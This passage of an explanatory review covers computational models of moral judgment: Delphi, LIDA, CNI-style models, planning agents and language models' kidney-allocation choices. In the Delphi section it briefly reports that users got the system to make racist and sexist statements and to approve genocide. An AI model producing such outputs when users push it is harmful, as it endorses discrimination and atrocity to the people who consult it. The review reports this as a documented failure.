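A Bayesian model needs a prior, which is the probability assigned to each possible set of weights before any answers come in. Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, argues that Kim and colleagues seem to have chosen theirs mainly for convenience, and that its shape has ethical implications. A normal distribution implies that nearly everyone's values lie close to the group's average, with only about 1 person in 16,000 more than four standard deviations away. One alternative that Sivill tried, a t-distribution with the same scale but heavier tails, puts about 1 person in 100 that far out.

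This matters most for people with unusual values, because a model with a normal prior tends to treat answers that are very rare in the group as errors and pull the estimates toward the average. Eight answers may not be enough to overcome that pull. A car company that relied on such estimates would underestimate how strongly some of its customers disagreed with the majority.

Sivill rebuilt the model with data from a German study in which 201 people took a series of virtual-reality drives and chose which of two lanes to drive into. It predicted 82 percent of choices. Accuracy improved when Sivill loosened the assumption about how much people differ, and also when Sivill loosened the one about how the weights correlate.

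The most accurate version, at 85.5 percent, used a questionnaire in which participants had rated general statements, such as that protecting oneself should have priority over protecting others. Sivill started each person's weights halfway between the group's average and that person's stated views. Sivill interprets these views as deontological, meaning that they concern whether an act is right or wrong in itself, and takes the result to support the idea that people combine such convictions with a concern for outcomes. But extra information about a person would probably improve predictions whatever kind of conviction it reflected. The improvement also varied greatly between parts of the data.

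Sivill then tried the method on a more varied set of 20 dilemmas, about subjects such as coma patients and bear attacks. Finding a list of features that fitted all of them was much harder. Accuracy rose as the list grew to seven features, then fell, and the fitting procedure failed at eleven. Readable weights are therefore practical for a narrow problem such as two lanes of traffic, but a robot that faces many kinds of situations would need a much longer list than this method could handle.

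### Verdicts without explicit rules

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy is a particularist, who believes that moral questions have right answers but that people can find them without principles. He suggested that neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong this way. Guarini examined the suggestion with small networks, first in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* and then in a 2013 paper.

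The later network classified cases in which Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die. Each case also gives motives or consequences, such as revenge, self-defense or saving many innocent people. Guarini fed in one phrase at a time, and the network kept a copy of its previous internal activity as a memory of the case so far. The correct output was 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one. Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others, without giving it any moral rules.

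Some of the cases resemble a thought experiment by Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which kidnappers connect a person to a violinist who will die without that person's kidneys. In Guarini's training data, letting someone die to escape an imposed burden was permissible, but killing someone for the same reason was not. The network followed this pattern in all 33 test cases of each kind.

Guarini then examined the 24 internal units that represented each case. In general, killing and revenge moved a case toward impermissible, while self-defense and escape from a burden moved it toward permissible. When Guarini tested some of these features separately, the network classified a killing with no further details as impermissible. It classified escaping a burden as permissible when a meaningless code replaced the act.

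Guarini concludes that the network had learned contributory standards, meaning that each feature always counts in the same direction, but how much it counts can depend on the rest of the case. This is a problem for Dancy's suggestion, because the network seems to have acquired something like principles without anyone stating them. The result also means researchers can sometimes recover rough weights from a model trained only on verdicts.

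The training method may have encouraged this result. Guarini found that the network learned much better when it had to classify each case as it came in, phrase by phrase. Training it this way could teach a network to give each phrase its own direction. The vocabulary was also tiny and consisted almost entirely of morally relevant features, so the network rarely had to separate them from irrelevant ones.

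### Moral associations between words

A network like Guarini's needs someone to supply the verdicts. Ramezani and Xu (2024), in *Moral Association Graph*, tried to infer people's moral views without any. They used studies in which participants see a cue word, such as "cigarette", and respond with the first words that come to mind. The score of a cue word *c* is

MAG(*c*) = responses to *c* that are moral words / all responses to *c*

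The moral words come from a dictionary of 1,705 terms based on moral foundations theory. If "cigarette" drew 300 responses and 45 of them were moral words such as "bad" or "killer", its score would be 45/300 = 0.15. The method needs no training, and anyone can see which responses produced a score.

Ramezani and Xu compared the scores with answers to the World Values Survey, an international poll that asks about issues such as abortion. In English, Dutch and Spanish, the scores matched the answers better than those from any other method they tried except GPT-4. In a test on individual words from news articles, the scores' correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.21 to 0.30, compared with 0.11 to 0.28 for GPT-3.5. These correlations are modest, and newer language models have since replaced both GPT models.

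The scores measure how moralized a topic is, not whether people think it is good or bad, so "murder" and "charity" could both score highly. The method scores a sentence by averaging the scores of its words, so "the nurse robbed the patient" and "the patient robbed the nurse" get the same score. The method is better suited to tracking changes in public attitudes than to judging sentences. Ramezani and Xu compared Spanish responses from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Among words whose moral associations had grown, those related to the pandemic had gained more than the others.

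### Delphi

The best-known attempt to learn verdicts directly was Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a model that predicts people's ethical judgments of everyday situations. A user typed in a short phrase and got a short verdict. Delphi classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. The public sent it more than four million queries.

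The researchers built Delphi from an 11-billion-parameter language model that had already learned to answer common-sense questions. They trained it further on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments from earlier datasets. People made fewer than 1.7 million separate judgments because the researchers produced many of the items by rewording others. For example, they replaced "kind" with "rude" in "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to create a statement for Delphi to reject.

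According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors easily got Delphi to make racist and sexist statements and even to approve of genocide, and the website added a disclaimer within days. Delphi also called it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, but called $15 billion wasteful. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reported that it had trouble with illegal acts, such as running a red light when in a hurry.

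The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), appeared more than three years later. It compares Delphi with several general-purpose language models on Norm Bank items that Delphi had not seen in training.

| Model | Correct verdicts (%) |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 92.8 |
| GPT-3, with examples in the prompt | 82.8 |
| GPT-4, without examples | 79.5 |
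| GPT-3.5, without examples | 79.4 |
| GPT-3, without examples | 60.2 |

The table only weakly supports Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that AI systems need explicit moral teaching. Giving GPT-3 a few examples raised its score by more than 22 points, past GPT-4's, so unfamiliarity with the kind of answer the test required probably explains much of the gap. Delphi was trained on items from the same collection. It also reached 86.9 percent after training on only 0.1 percent of the data, which suggests that most of the necessary knowledge was already in the model or that many of the items were easy.

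The researchers also tested Delphi for bias. They combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups, as in "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi gave the wrong answer in 1.3 percent of cases, most often about people who were poor or homeless or who came from regions in conflict. When the statements said that people "should have" these rights, the error rate fell to 0.2 percent. Some of the original errors may therefore have described how people are treated rather than how they should be treated.

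To reduce the errors, the researchers had people correct Delphi's answers to about 78,000 queries selected from the public website, many of them about race, gender and other identities. Training on these corrections roughly halved the error rates, to 0.7 and 0.1 percent. Delphi's answers about other cultures remained uneven. It classified eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there find it offensive.

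A second version, Delphi-Hybrid, adds explicit rules. Given a query such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs", it collects Delphi's verdicts on the whole event, on paraphrases of it and on its parts. It also applies ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as rules against killing and causing pain. It then checks all these judgments for contradictions and selects which to keep. Keeping a Delphi verdict on the event or a paraphrase scores 3 points, and keeping any other judgment scores 1. Each contradiction removed adds another point.

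In a hypothetical case, Delphi accepts the original query but condemns one paraphrase of it and the word "genocide" on its own. Two rules also condemn the act, so the first verdict contradicts the other four.

| Judgments kept | Points for judgments | Contradictions removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Only the approval | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Only the four condemnations | 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6 | 4 | 10 |

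The program drops the approval, and a majority vote among the remaining judgments condemns the act. A user can see which judgments led to the verdict. Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7 points more accurate than Delphi on difficult queries from the public, but 2 points less accurate on the Norm Bank.

General-purpose language models have since taken over Delphi's role. After training them on text, developers adjust them using feedback on whole answers, including people's ratings. People can discuss a long case with these models and get reasons for a verdict or questions about missing facts, while Delphi could only attach a few words to a phrase. The scores for GPT-3 and GPT-4 are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026. The newer models do not come with a table of moral weights either. But a tester can estimate some of their weights from their answers to many dilemmas, by fitting a choice model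 like the one Kim and colleagues fitted to people.

### Average opinion and moral truth

If 70 of 100 people call an act wrong and 30 call it acceptable, a network trained like Delphi predicts their answers best by giving "wrong" a probability of 70 percent. If the program then prints only its most likely answer, the user sees "it's wrong" and doesn't learn that 30 people disagreed. As with the ages of crash victims, the majority's view may be wrong even if the network predicts it accurately.

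Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, make this objection to Delphi and to the project of generating moral verdicts in general. They compare the project with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was nearly right. Anyone can check an ox's weight on a scale, but there is no such measurement for a moral question. They point out that most people in parts of Europe hold prejudices against Roma, and a model trained on local opinion could learn those prejudices as morality.

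The result also depends on who was asked. In the datasets behind Delphi that report annotators' backgrounds, most annotators were white Americans. Many of the situations came from Reddit, including the forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. A skewed sample can change the result greatly. If 95 percent of people in one country and 20 percent in another find it acceptable to eat with the left hand, a sample of 90 people from the first country and 10 from the second would give an approval rate of 87.5 percent. A sample of 10 from the first and 90 from the second would give 27.5 percent.

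Talat and colleagues also argue that moral views develop through debate, and that a model's verdict leaves people with nobody to argue with. Delphi cannot take responsibility for its verdicts, and the annotators did not know how Delphi would use their answers.

Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi is descriptive. They publish the judgments without endorsing them, and say that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. They defend the method by citing the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that collecting many people's judgments of particular cases could reveal common moral patterns. They argue that learning from many people leaves less room for the researchers' own values than choosing a few principles would. Rawls later held that ethics must "work from both ends", using principles to correct shared prejudices and using judgments about cases to correct the principles. Jiang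 and colleagues present Delphi as the first half of that process and Delphi-Hybrid as a step toward the second. They also cite research in law, anthropology and psychology which finds that societies share much of their morality.

Delphi's answers were worded as verdicts such as "it's wrong", which most users would take as advice. The claim that Delphi only describes people's opinions would be convincing if the answers had read "most of the Americans surveyed would call this wrong". Talat and colleagues conclude that any system that generates moral verdicts is normative, whatever its makers intend. That seems too strong, since someone can publish a clearly labeled prediction of people's opinions without endorsing them, but it is a fair criticism of how Delphi's answers were worded.

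Jiang and colleagues' own test for bias also does more than describe people's opinions. It counts every denial of a human right as an error, no matter how many people would agree with the denial. So in practice both sides accept that average opinion can be wrong. They disagree about whether adding principles to a model of opinion can produce a machine that ought to give moral verdicts.

Talat and colleagues would prefer machines with built-in safeguards that, like seat belts, need no moral reasoning. A hospital could follow this advice by programming its robot to call a nurse whenever it detects a person on the floor. That would help the visitor in the corridor without a model of anyone's opinions. The rule would not settle whether the robot should wait with her until the nurse arrived or carry on with the drug, so somebody would still have to decide how much each patient's need should count.

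## Noticing and settling a moral conflict

Suppose the hospital has decided how much each patient's need should count. Its robot adds 9 points for helping the collapsed visitor and subtracts 8 for delaying the drug, so stopping scores 1 and driving on scores 0. On its way back, with nothing to deliver, the robot finds a dropped pen. Picking it up scores 1 and leaving it scores 0. The robot chooses the better option both times. Only the first case involved a moral conflict, but the final scores are the same in both, so they can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

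A machine that faces a moral conflict must detect the conflict, choose an act, and record what its choice gave up. A single utility score is enough only for choosing the act. The record matters because the overridden obligation still counts. If the robot stops for the visitor, the ward staff need to know that the drug will be late, and a program that has kept only the number 1 can't tell them.

Close scores do not reveal a conflict either. Two equally short routes to the ward score the same without any conflict, and breaking a small promise to save a life involves a conflict even though the scores are very far apart. To detect the conflict, a program has to keep the 9 and the 8 separate long enough to compare them.

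### Planning agents that anticipate pride and self-reproach

Battaglino, Damiano and Lesmo (2013), in *Emotional Range in Value-sensitive Deliberation*, designed an agent that stores its values separately from its goals. They had virtual companions and story characters in mind, so they wanted believable behavior, including giving in to temptation. Their main example is Max, who wants a chocolate candy that belongs to Mary. The agent works in a repeating cycle:

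1. It compares its beliefs with a list of conditions that violate each of its values. If one of them holds, such as a theft in progress, the value is "at stake".
2. It adopts the goal of restoring each value at stake, alongside ordinary goals such as eating candy.
3. It looks for plans that would achieve these goals, and works out which other goals and values each plan would help or harm. It fills in only part of each plan, to save time.
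4. It estimates how much joy, distress, pride and self-reproach each plan would bring.
5. It carries out the first action of the best plan, observes the result and begins again.

Joy comes from achieving goals, distress from blocking them, pride from restoring values and self-reproach from putting values at stake. If a plan has a probability of success *P* and takes effort *E*, then

joy = *P* × (importance of the goals achieved) / *E*

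self-reproach = *P* × (sum of *r* + *d* for the values put at stake) / *E*

where *r* is how important a value is to the agent and *d* is how widely society shares it. Distress has the same form as joy, and pride the same form as self-reproach. The plan's score is

*u* = (joy + pride) − (distress + self-reproach)

Suppose the candy has an importance of 1, honesty has *r* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.8, and every plan takes an effort of 1. Stealing the candy would succeed 90 percent of the time, and asking Mary for it 40 percent.

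*u*(steal) = 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 × 1.4 = −0.36

*u*(ask) = 0.4 × 1 = 0.40

Max asks. If honesty had *r* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.2, stealing would score 0.9 − 0.27 = 0.63, and Max would steal.

The emotions are simpler than their names suggest. All four contain the same factor, *P*/*E*, so the agent just adds up weights and multiplies the total by that factor. When every plan scores below zero, the agent oddly prefers plans that are harder or more likely to fail. Doubling the effort of the theft, for example, would raise its score from −0.36 to −0.18. The term for society's opinion is also risky, because a value that matters to the agent at 0.6 counts for nothing if society rejects it at −0.6. Battaglino and colleagues had not yet implemented the agent, and a few test runs would probably have exposed these problems.

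The formula also hides conflicts, as any single score does. Battaglino (2013), in *Agents with a Moral Dimension*, acknowledges that the agent does not explicitly detect moral dilemmas. An earlier design by Battaglino and Damiano did detect them, treating two plans as a dilemma if each would restore a value that the other would put at stake. In the hospital corridor, stopping protects the visitor but puts the patient at risk, and driving on does the reverse, so the earlier design would report a dilemma.

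This test takes a lot of computation because the program has to compare every plan with every other. Ten plans require 45 comparisons, and a thousand require 499,500. The test would also report a dilemma in the corridor even if the robot could protect both people by summoning a nurse as it drove on. To prevent this, a designer would have to add a search for a plan that puts no value at stake.

The 2013 agent keeps a better record. After it acts, it stores each emotion with its type, strength and cause, so if Max steals the candy, the program has an entry for self-reproach about honesty, not just a lower total. While a value remains violated, it also stays on the list of values at stake and generates a goal to restore it. A robot built this way could stop for the visitor and then look for another way to get the drug to the ward.

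### Proposals and objections in LIDA

In *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, Wallach, Franklin and Allen (2010) argue that moral decisions mostly use the same mental processes as other decisions. They show how such decisions could work in LIDA, a general model of human cognition that programmers had only partly built. An earlier program from the same project assigned American sailors to new posts.

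LIDA follows global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed as an account of consciousness. In this theory, many specialized processes work in parallel and compete for attention, and whatever wins becomes available to all the others. In LIDA this happens in cycles of about 300 milliseconds, which overlap, so a person completes five to ten per second.

One cycle of the hospital robot could go like this:

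1. Its cameras detect a shape, and its perceptual memory classifies the shape as a person who is lying down and not moving. LIDA represents feelings as items in this memory with positive or negative values, so the sight may also activate something like alarm.
2. The program combines this with related memories and recent information, such as the patient's need for the drug, to form a picture of the situation.
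3. Small programs called attention codelets each promote part of the picture. One promotes the motionless person, another the deadline and a third a wet patch on the floor.
4. The part with the highest activation wins, and LIDA broadcasts it to the whole system. Stored actions that fit it, such as calling a nurse, become candidates.
5. The robot carries out one of the candidates, and the result becomes input for later cycles.

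In familiar situations, a single cycle can select an action. New situations tend to start a deliberation that lasts many cycles. Wallach and colleagues model this deliberation by adapting an idea from William James. Some codelets propose actions, some object to them and others support them. In one example, an employee thinks of copying the office's Photoshop onto a home computer. This thought retrieves from memory the rule against stealing, which one codelet uses to object. Another supports copying on the grounds that most of the work would be for the company.

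A timer decides when the argument ends. It starts when a proposal wins attention, stops and resets when an objection does, and restarts after a supporting argument or a new proposal. If it runs out, the program acts on the current proposal. Here is how the robot's deliberation might go, with invented numbers:

| Cycle | What wins attention | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proposal: drive around her | Starts at 8 cycles |
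| 4 | Objection: she is not responding | Stops |
| 6 | Proposal: call a nurse and drive on | Starts at 7 cycles |
| 9 | Objection: she will be alone until the nurse comes | Stops |
| 11 | Support: the nurse is 30 seconds away | Starts at 6 cycles |
| 17 | No further objection | Runs out, and the robot calls the nurse and drives on |

At human speed, this would take two or three seconds. Each restart gives the timer less time, so the argument cannot go on forever. Each idea also loses activation every time it wins attention. Suppose an objection's activation starts at 0.8, halves each time it wins and must be at least 0.3 for it to win. The objection will win at 0.8 and at 0.4, then drop to 0.2 and disappear from the argument, even if nothing has answered it.

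Wallach and colleagues accept that some objections will remain when time runs out. They aim to consider as much morally relevant information as the available time allows, and people also stop deliberating before they have answered every doubt. But letting an objection's activation fade is a poor way to settle it in a machine that is supposed to judge well. A designer could instead lower the activation only when a supporting argument addresses the objection, and let the deadline end the deliberation.

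LIDA detects a conflict only when an objection wins attention, so it needs a built-in or learned codelet that responds to the relevant kind of fact. Wallach and colleagues say that morally sensitive codelets still have to be designed. Habit can also prevent an objection from arising. If the rule against copying software wins attention often enough, LIDA makes it part of perception, and the temptation no longer leads to a proposal. This saves time, but a robot that had steered around hundreds of laundry bags could, out of habit, steer around the visitor in a single cycle without any objection arising.

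LIDA keeps a partial record of what a choice gave up. It stores everything that wins attention in its memory for events, including objections that are later overruled, although these memories can fade. It also creates a codelet to check whether an action has its expected result. If the nurse does not arrive, the mismatch can win attention and lead LIDA to reconsider its choice. But LIDA does not mark the time the visitor spent alone as a loss the robot should try to make up for.

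### Emotion, reason and other motives

In LIDA, any number of considerations can compete. The psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory describes a conflict between just two processes, fast emotional reaction and slower reasoning. When people consider pushing a man off a footbridge to save five others, emotion makes them object, while reasoning leads them to conclude that five lives are worth more than one. Emotion tends to produce deontological judgments, and reasoning tends to produce utilitarian ones, which favor the best total outcome.

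*Norm conflicts and morality* (Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer, 2026) summarizes some of the evidence. Greene and colleagues linked utilitarian choices to activity in brain areas involved in cognitive control, and deontological choices to areas involved in emotion. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, who show little guilt or empathy, are more willing than other people to sacrifice one person to save several. Greene and colleagues also found that a distracting mental task interfered with utilitarian judgments in particular, as expected if those judgments depend on effortful reasoning.

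*Two Models of Moral Judgment* (Bretz and Sun, 2018) compared a computer model of this kind of conflict between emotion and reason with a model based on motivation. A motivational model can include more than two forces. Someone may refuse to push the man because harming him feels terrible, because other people would condemn it, or because rules matter to them, and these motives can vary separately. The emotion-reason theory accounts for the data its supporters originally offered for it. The motivational model reproduced those data and a wider range of findings.

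This favors the motivational model, though a model with more motives can also fit more patterns by adjusting their strengths. Predicting new results with the strengths already fixed would be a harder test.

Dual-process theory would also be an incomplete guide for the hospital robot, because it describes a clash between two ways of thinking, whereas a moral conflict is between features of a situation. The visitor and the patient both need help, and either need could provoke sympathy or be included in a calculation. A program that looked only for disagreement between its "emotional" and "reasoning" parts might miss this conflict in the corridor, even if it detected the one on the footbridge.

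### The CNI model

Standard trolley problems are a poor measure of how people settle moral conflicts, because people can give the same answer for different reasons. The deontological answer is always to do nothing, so a person who chooses it may have a principle against killing or may dislike getting involved. Someone who chooses the utilitarian answer, which always requires sacrificing a person, may want to save lives or may not mind killing.

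Gawronski and colleagues introduced the CNI model in 2017 to separate these explanations. They varied two things independently: whether the benefits of acting exceed the costs, and whether a moral norm forbids the act or requires it. The letters stand for consequences, norms and inaction. The model treats each response as the result of a series of steps:

```
Do consequences decide?
|-- yes (probability C): choose the better outcome
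`-- no (1 - C): do norms decide?
    |-- yes (N): follow the norm
    `-- no (1 - N): ignore both
        |-- do nothing (I)
        `-- act (1 - I)
```

Suppose C = 0.3, N = 0.5 and I = 0.6. A person ignores both consequences and norms with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and then acts with probability 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. This adds 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14 to the chance of acting in every kind of case.

| Norm | Benefits of acting | Chance of acting |
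|---|---|---|
| Forbids the act | Greater than costs | 0.30 + 0.14 = 0.44 |
| Requires the act | Greater than costs | 0.30 + 0.35 + 0.14 = 0.79 |
| Forbids the act | Smaller than costs | 0.14 |
| Requires the act | Smaller than costs | 0.35 + 0.14 = 0.49 |

A researcher can calculate C, N and I from the last column. The two cases in which a norm forbids the act differ by C, so C = 0.44 − 0.14 = 0.30. Changing "forbids" to "requires" adds 0.35, which is (1 − C) × N, so N = 0.35 / 0.7 = 0.5. The remaining 0.14 is (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I), so I = 0.6.

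Separating the three influences changed at least one well-known result. People with more psychopathic traits make more utilitarian choices in standard dilemmas, but studies using the CNI model have tended to find that they are less sensitive to both consequences and norms. They seem more willing to sacrifice someone whether or not it does any good.

But the model does not represent conflict. When a person decides by consequences, norms have no influence, even if the person is well aware of them. People ignore both with probability 0.35 in every row of the table, although norms and consequences conflict in the first and last rows and agree in the other two. The model also assumes that C and N are the same in all four cases. This implies that a chance to save five lives and a chance to prevent mild discomfort are equally likely to make someone decide by consequences.

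### Letting people decline to choose

Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer added a third answer, "skip", for people who cannot decide. Their 2024 CNIS model includes a probability *S* of skipping when neither consequences nor norms determine the answer. The model worked much better when C and N could differ between kinds of case. Their 2026 version, the Conflict model, adds two probabilities for cases in which norms and consequences clash. *Con* is the probability that a person detects the clash, and *Res* is the probability that someone who detects it resolves it. People who resolve it follow consequences with probability C / (C + N), and otherwise follow the norm. People who detect it but cannot resolve it skip the question.

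Suppose C and N are 0.3 and 0.5 as before, *S* = 0.1, *Con* = 0.4 and *Res* = 0.75. The predicted rates of skipping are

norms and consequences agree: 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.035

norms and consequences clash: 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.121

We should therefore expect people to skip about 12 percent of the clashing cases and only 3.5 percent of the others. The CNI model with only a skip option added predicts 3.5 percent for both kinds of case.

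In the first experiment, 787 people completed two sessions a week apart, judging 12 scenarios in each. They skipped scenarios that involved a conflict more often than those that didn't. Of the models that Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer compared, only those with the extra steps for handling conflict matched the overall frequencies of acting, not acting and skipping. These models also scored better than the others after a penalty for their greater complexity.

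Participants in this experiment also judged a disagreement between two fictional people who had answered the scenarios in opposite ways. About 54 percent consistently sided with the deontological answer and 22 percent with the utilitarian one. Another 10 percent accepted sacrifices as a side effect of saving others but not as a means to it, as the principle of double effect recommends. The difference between means and side effects influenced choices in every group, including people who did not endorse it. The wording may explain part of this influence, since victims "will die" in the scenarios where the sacrifice is a means and "will highly likely die" in those where it is a side effect.

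The second experiment tested whether *Con* measures conflict that people actually feel. After each case, 1,013 people rated how torn they felt on a scale from 1 to 7. They felt about two points more torn when norms and consequences clashed, and those with a higher *Con* tended to show a larger difference. The correlation was moderate (0.34) among people encouraged to skip and weak (0.13) among those discouraged from skipping.

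How often people express indecision depends heavily on whether they think it is acceptable. The researchers told one group that people usually skip at most 10 percent of difficult scenarios, and another group that people usually skip at least 25 percent. The first group skipped about 2 percent of the clashing cases and the second skipped 13 percent.

In the third experiment, 605 people answered either with or without the skip option. Those who had the option were more confident on average when they chose, which suggests that the two-answer format forces people to decide when they would prefer not to. The CNI model failed to reproduce even the average choices in the two-answer group, for which it was designed. The Conflict model reproduced the averages in the three-answer group but not all of the variation.

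These results are strong evidence that the CNI model leaves out something important about how people decide. They are less useful for building a machine that detects conflicts. The researchers wrote the scenarios and specified in the model which ones contained a conflict, so *Con* measures how often people notice a known conflict, not how they find it.

People can also feel a conflict and then settle it. Gautheron, Quinton and Smeding (2024), in *Conflict in moral and nonmoral decision making*, looked for signs of such conflict in hand movements. They asked 42 students whether they would perform everyday actions, such as telling a white lie or writing an email, and attached a small or large gain or loss of money to some of them. The students answered by moving a mouse to a point on a continuous scale, and detours in the mouse's path could reveal a pull toward another answer. Money changed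 the students' answers less for moral actions than for other actions, though they still compromised on the moral ones.

Gautheron and colleagues then simulated the movements with a line of artificial neurons, one for each point on the scale. Each consideration excites the neurons near the answer it favors, so conflicting considerations create two competing peaks. The simulation fitted the students' movements better when moral information arrived earlier than when it had more weight. The sample was small, and the conflict was between morality and money. Researchers would have to set one moral consideration against another to find out whether conflicts between them work the same way.

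### Who gets the kidney?

Language models can choose between moral considerations without a planning agent or decision tree. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compares language models' choices with people's when two patients need the same kidney. The cases and human answers came from three earlier studies, and the nine models tested included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. All nine date from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not hold for the models people use in late 2026.

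The first set contained 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, in how much they drank or in how many family members depended on them. Each model judged the whole set 60 times. The models mostly agreed with the human majority when only age or drinking differed, favoring younger patients and lighter drinkers. They agreed with the majority much less about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku even preferred the patient with fewer dependents.

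In the second set, patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and were either healthy or in remission from skin cancer. These traits give eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs, which 289 people had judged. People generally put age first, but sometimes chose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and was in remission. The DeepSeek models chose the younger patient every time, regardless of drinking or health. Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker.

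Dickerson and colleagues compare such behavior to a lexicographic ordering, which works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Suppose a person gives 3 points for youth, 2 for light drinking and 2 for good health. A young heavy drinker with a history of cancer gets 3 points, and an older light drinker in good health gets 4, so the older patient receives the kidney. If youth were worth 5 points, the younger patient would win every comparison.

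The example also shows why the DeepSeek result is ambiguous. A model that gives youth 5 points still makes trade-offs, but the other two features combined are never worth enough to outweigh youth. With only two ages in the test, it makes the same choices as a model that gives youth absolute priority. Comparing a sick 50-year-old with a healthy 51-year-old would help distinguish the two models.

The third set contrasted easy cases, in which one patient was better on every feature, with cases that had divided people. The models agreed with people on the easy cases but often went against the majority on the others. For example, they gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add, while people gave more weight to time spent waiting. A developer who tested a model only on easy cases would find almost nothing wrong with its priorities.

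The models also gave more uniform answers than people. In the first set, 17 percent of human answers differed from the majority's choice, compared with 0.2 to 6 percent of each model's answers. This comparison is not quite fair, because the human figure comes mainly from differences between people, each of whom might answer consistently if asked again. Dickerson and colleagues reply that many users may consult the same model, so its answers will hide the disagreement among people. That is a good reason to worry about relying on one model, but it does not show that the model is overconfident about a particular case.

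A better test of indecision is whether a model declines to choose when given the option. Dickerson and colleagues repeated the first set but let participants flip a coin. People did so across most of the cases, whereas the models almost never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped the coin more than the other models, but still much less often than people. They then replaced the coin flip with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information", but the models rarely chose those either.

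Training made models flip a coin more often but did not teach them when to do it. The researchers trained four smaller open models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people, then had the models predict ten more from each person. Qwen3 14B's accuracy rose from 58 to 77 percent when a coin flip was not an option, and from 45 to 66 percent when it was. None of the four models had flipped coins before training. Afterward they often did, but in more than 60 percent of those cases the person had chosen a patient. The models also missed more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had flipped.

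Part of the difficulty may be that the age, drinking and dependents of two patients do not contain enough information to predict when a particular person will hesitate. A small neural network and a decision tree trained on the same data did about as well as Qwen3, with accuracies of 67 and 64 percent when coin flips were allowed.

### When to decline a decision

Flipping a coin still settles the case, because one of the patients gets the kidney, and if their claims are equal, it gives each a fair chance. Asking for more information postpones the decision, and passing the case to a doctor gives the decision to someone else. A survey participant can skip a question without doing any of these things or harming anyone, but a robot that fails to choose in the corridor leaves the visitor on the floor and the patient without the drug.

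Whether to ask for help depends partly on what the delay would cost. Suppose that the robot would choose correctly with probability *p* and a nurse with probability *q*. If a wrong choice costs *L* and waiting for the nurse costs *D*, the robot should ask when

(*q* − *p*) × *L* > *D*

With *p* = 0.70, *q* = 0.95 and *L* = 20, asking is worth 0.25 × 20 = 5. The robot should ask if the harm from waiting is 2, but act at once if the harm is 8, as it might be if the visitor had stopped breathing.

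The formula assumes that one choice is correct and that the nurse is more likely to make it. When reasonable people disagree, as they do about many of the kidney cases, there may be no probability of choosing correctly to estimate. There can still be good reason to hand over the decision, because a hospital has people whose job is to make it and who can answer for it afterward.

Sometimes a computer has no practical way to pass a moral decision to a person. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) gives three reasons for leaving some moral decisions to computers. There may be too little time, as when a self-driving car has only a fraction of a second. The decision may be too small to bother a person with, such as which advertisement to show, though millions of these decisions together may matter a great deal. Or the moral choice may be part of a problem too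 complicated for people to solve by hand, such as matching patients in a kidney exchange, where patients with incompatible donors trade those donors. In all of these cases, people can still decide in advance what the computer should prioritize.

People's indecision is not always worth copying. In Penn State's *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), Hosseini says that people may express indecision "because they don't want to accept agency". That is understandable in a survey participant, but a doctor who refused to choose for that reason while the kidney deteriorated would fail both patients. In the skip experiments, a sentence of instructions changed the rate of skipping from 2 to 13 percent, so a developer who trains a model to hesitate as often as people do may be reproducing an effect of the survey's wording.

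It would be better to train a model to hesitate when hesitating helps. It should ask for a missing fact if someone can supply it in time and the answer could change the decision. It should flip a coin only if the competing claims are about equal, which is different from being hard to compare. Being unable to say whether one patient's three children outweigh another patient's six extra years on the waiting list does not show that the two claims are equal.

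A robot also needs something useful to do while a conflict remains unresolved, because doing nothing favors one of the outcomes. In the corridor, it could stay beside the visitor, call a nurse and ask the ward whether someone can come for the drug. Its message should give the reasons on both sides, such as "visitor not responding, drug due in six minutes", so that whoever takes over understands the conflict immediately.

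## Judging cases that no simple rule settles

Suppose the ward staff reply that nobody can come for the drug. Once the nurse has reached the visitor, the robot drives to the elevator and finds five people waiting for it. One of its rules is to wait its turn. Most people would probably let it go first with an urgent drug, but would object if it were carrying clean towels. A programmer could add an exception for urgent drugs, but would soon need others, such as one for a technician who has come to fix the elevator. People judge such exceptions easily, even ones they have never encountered.

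### When people accept cutting in line

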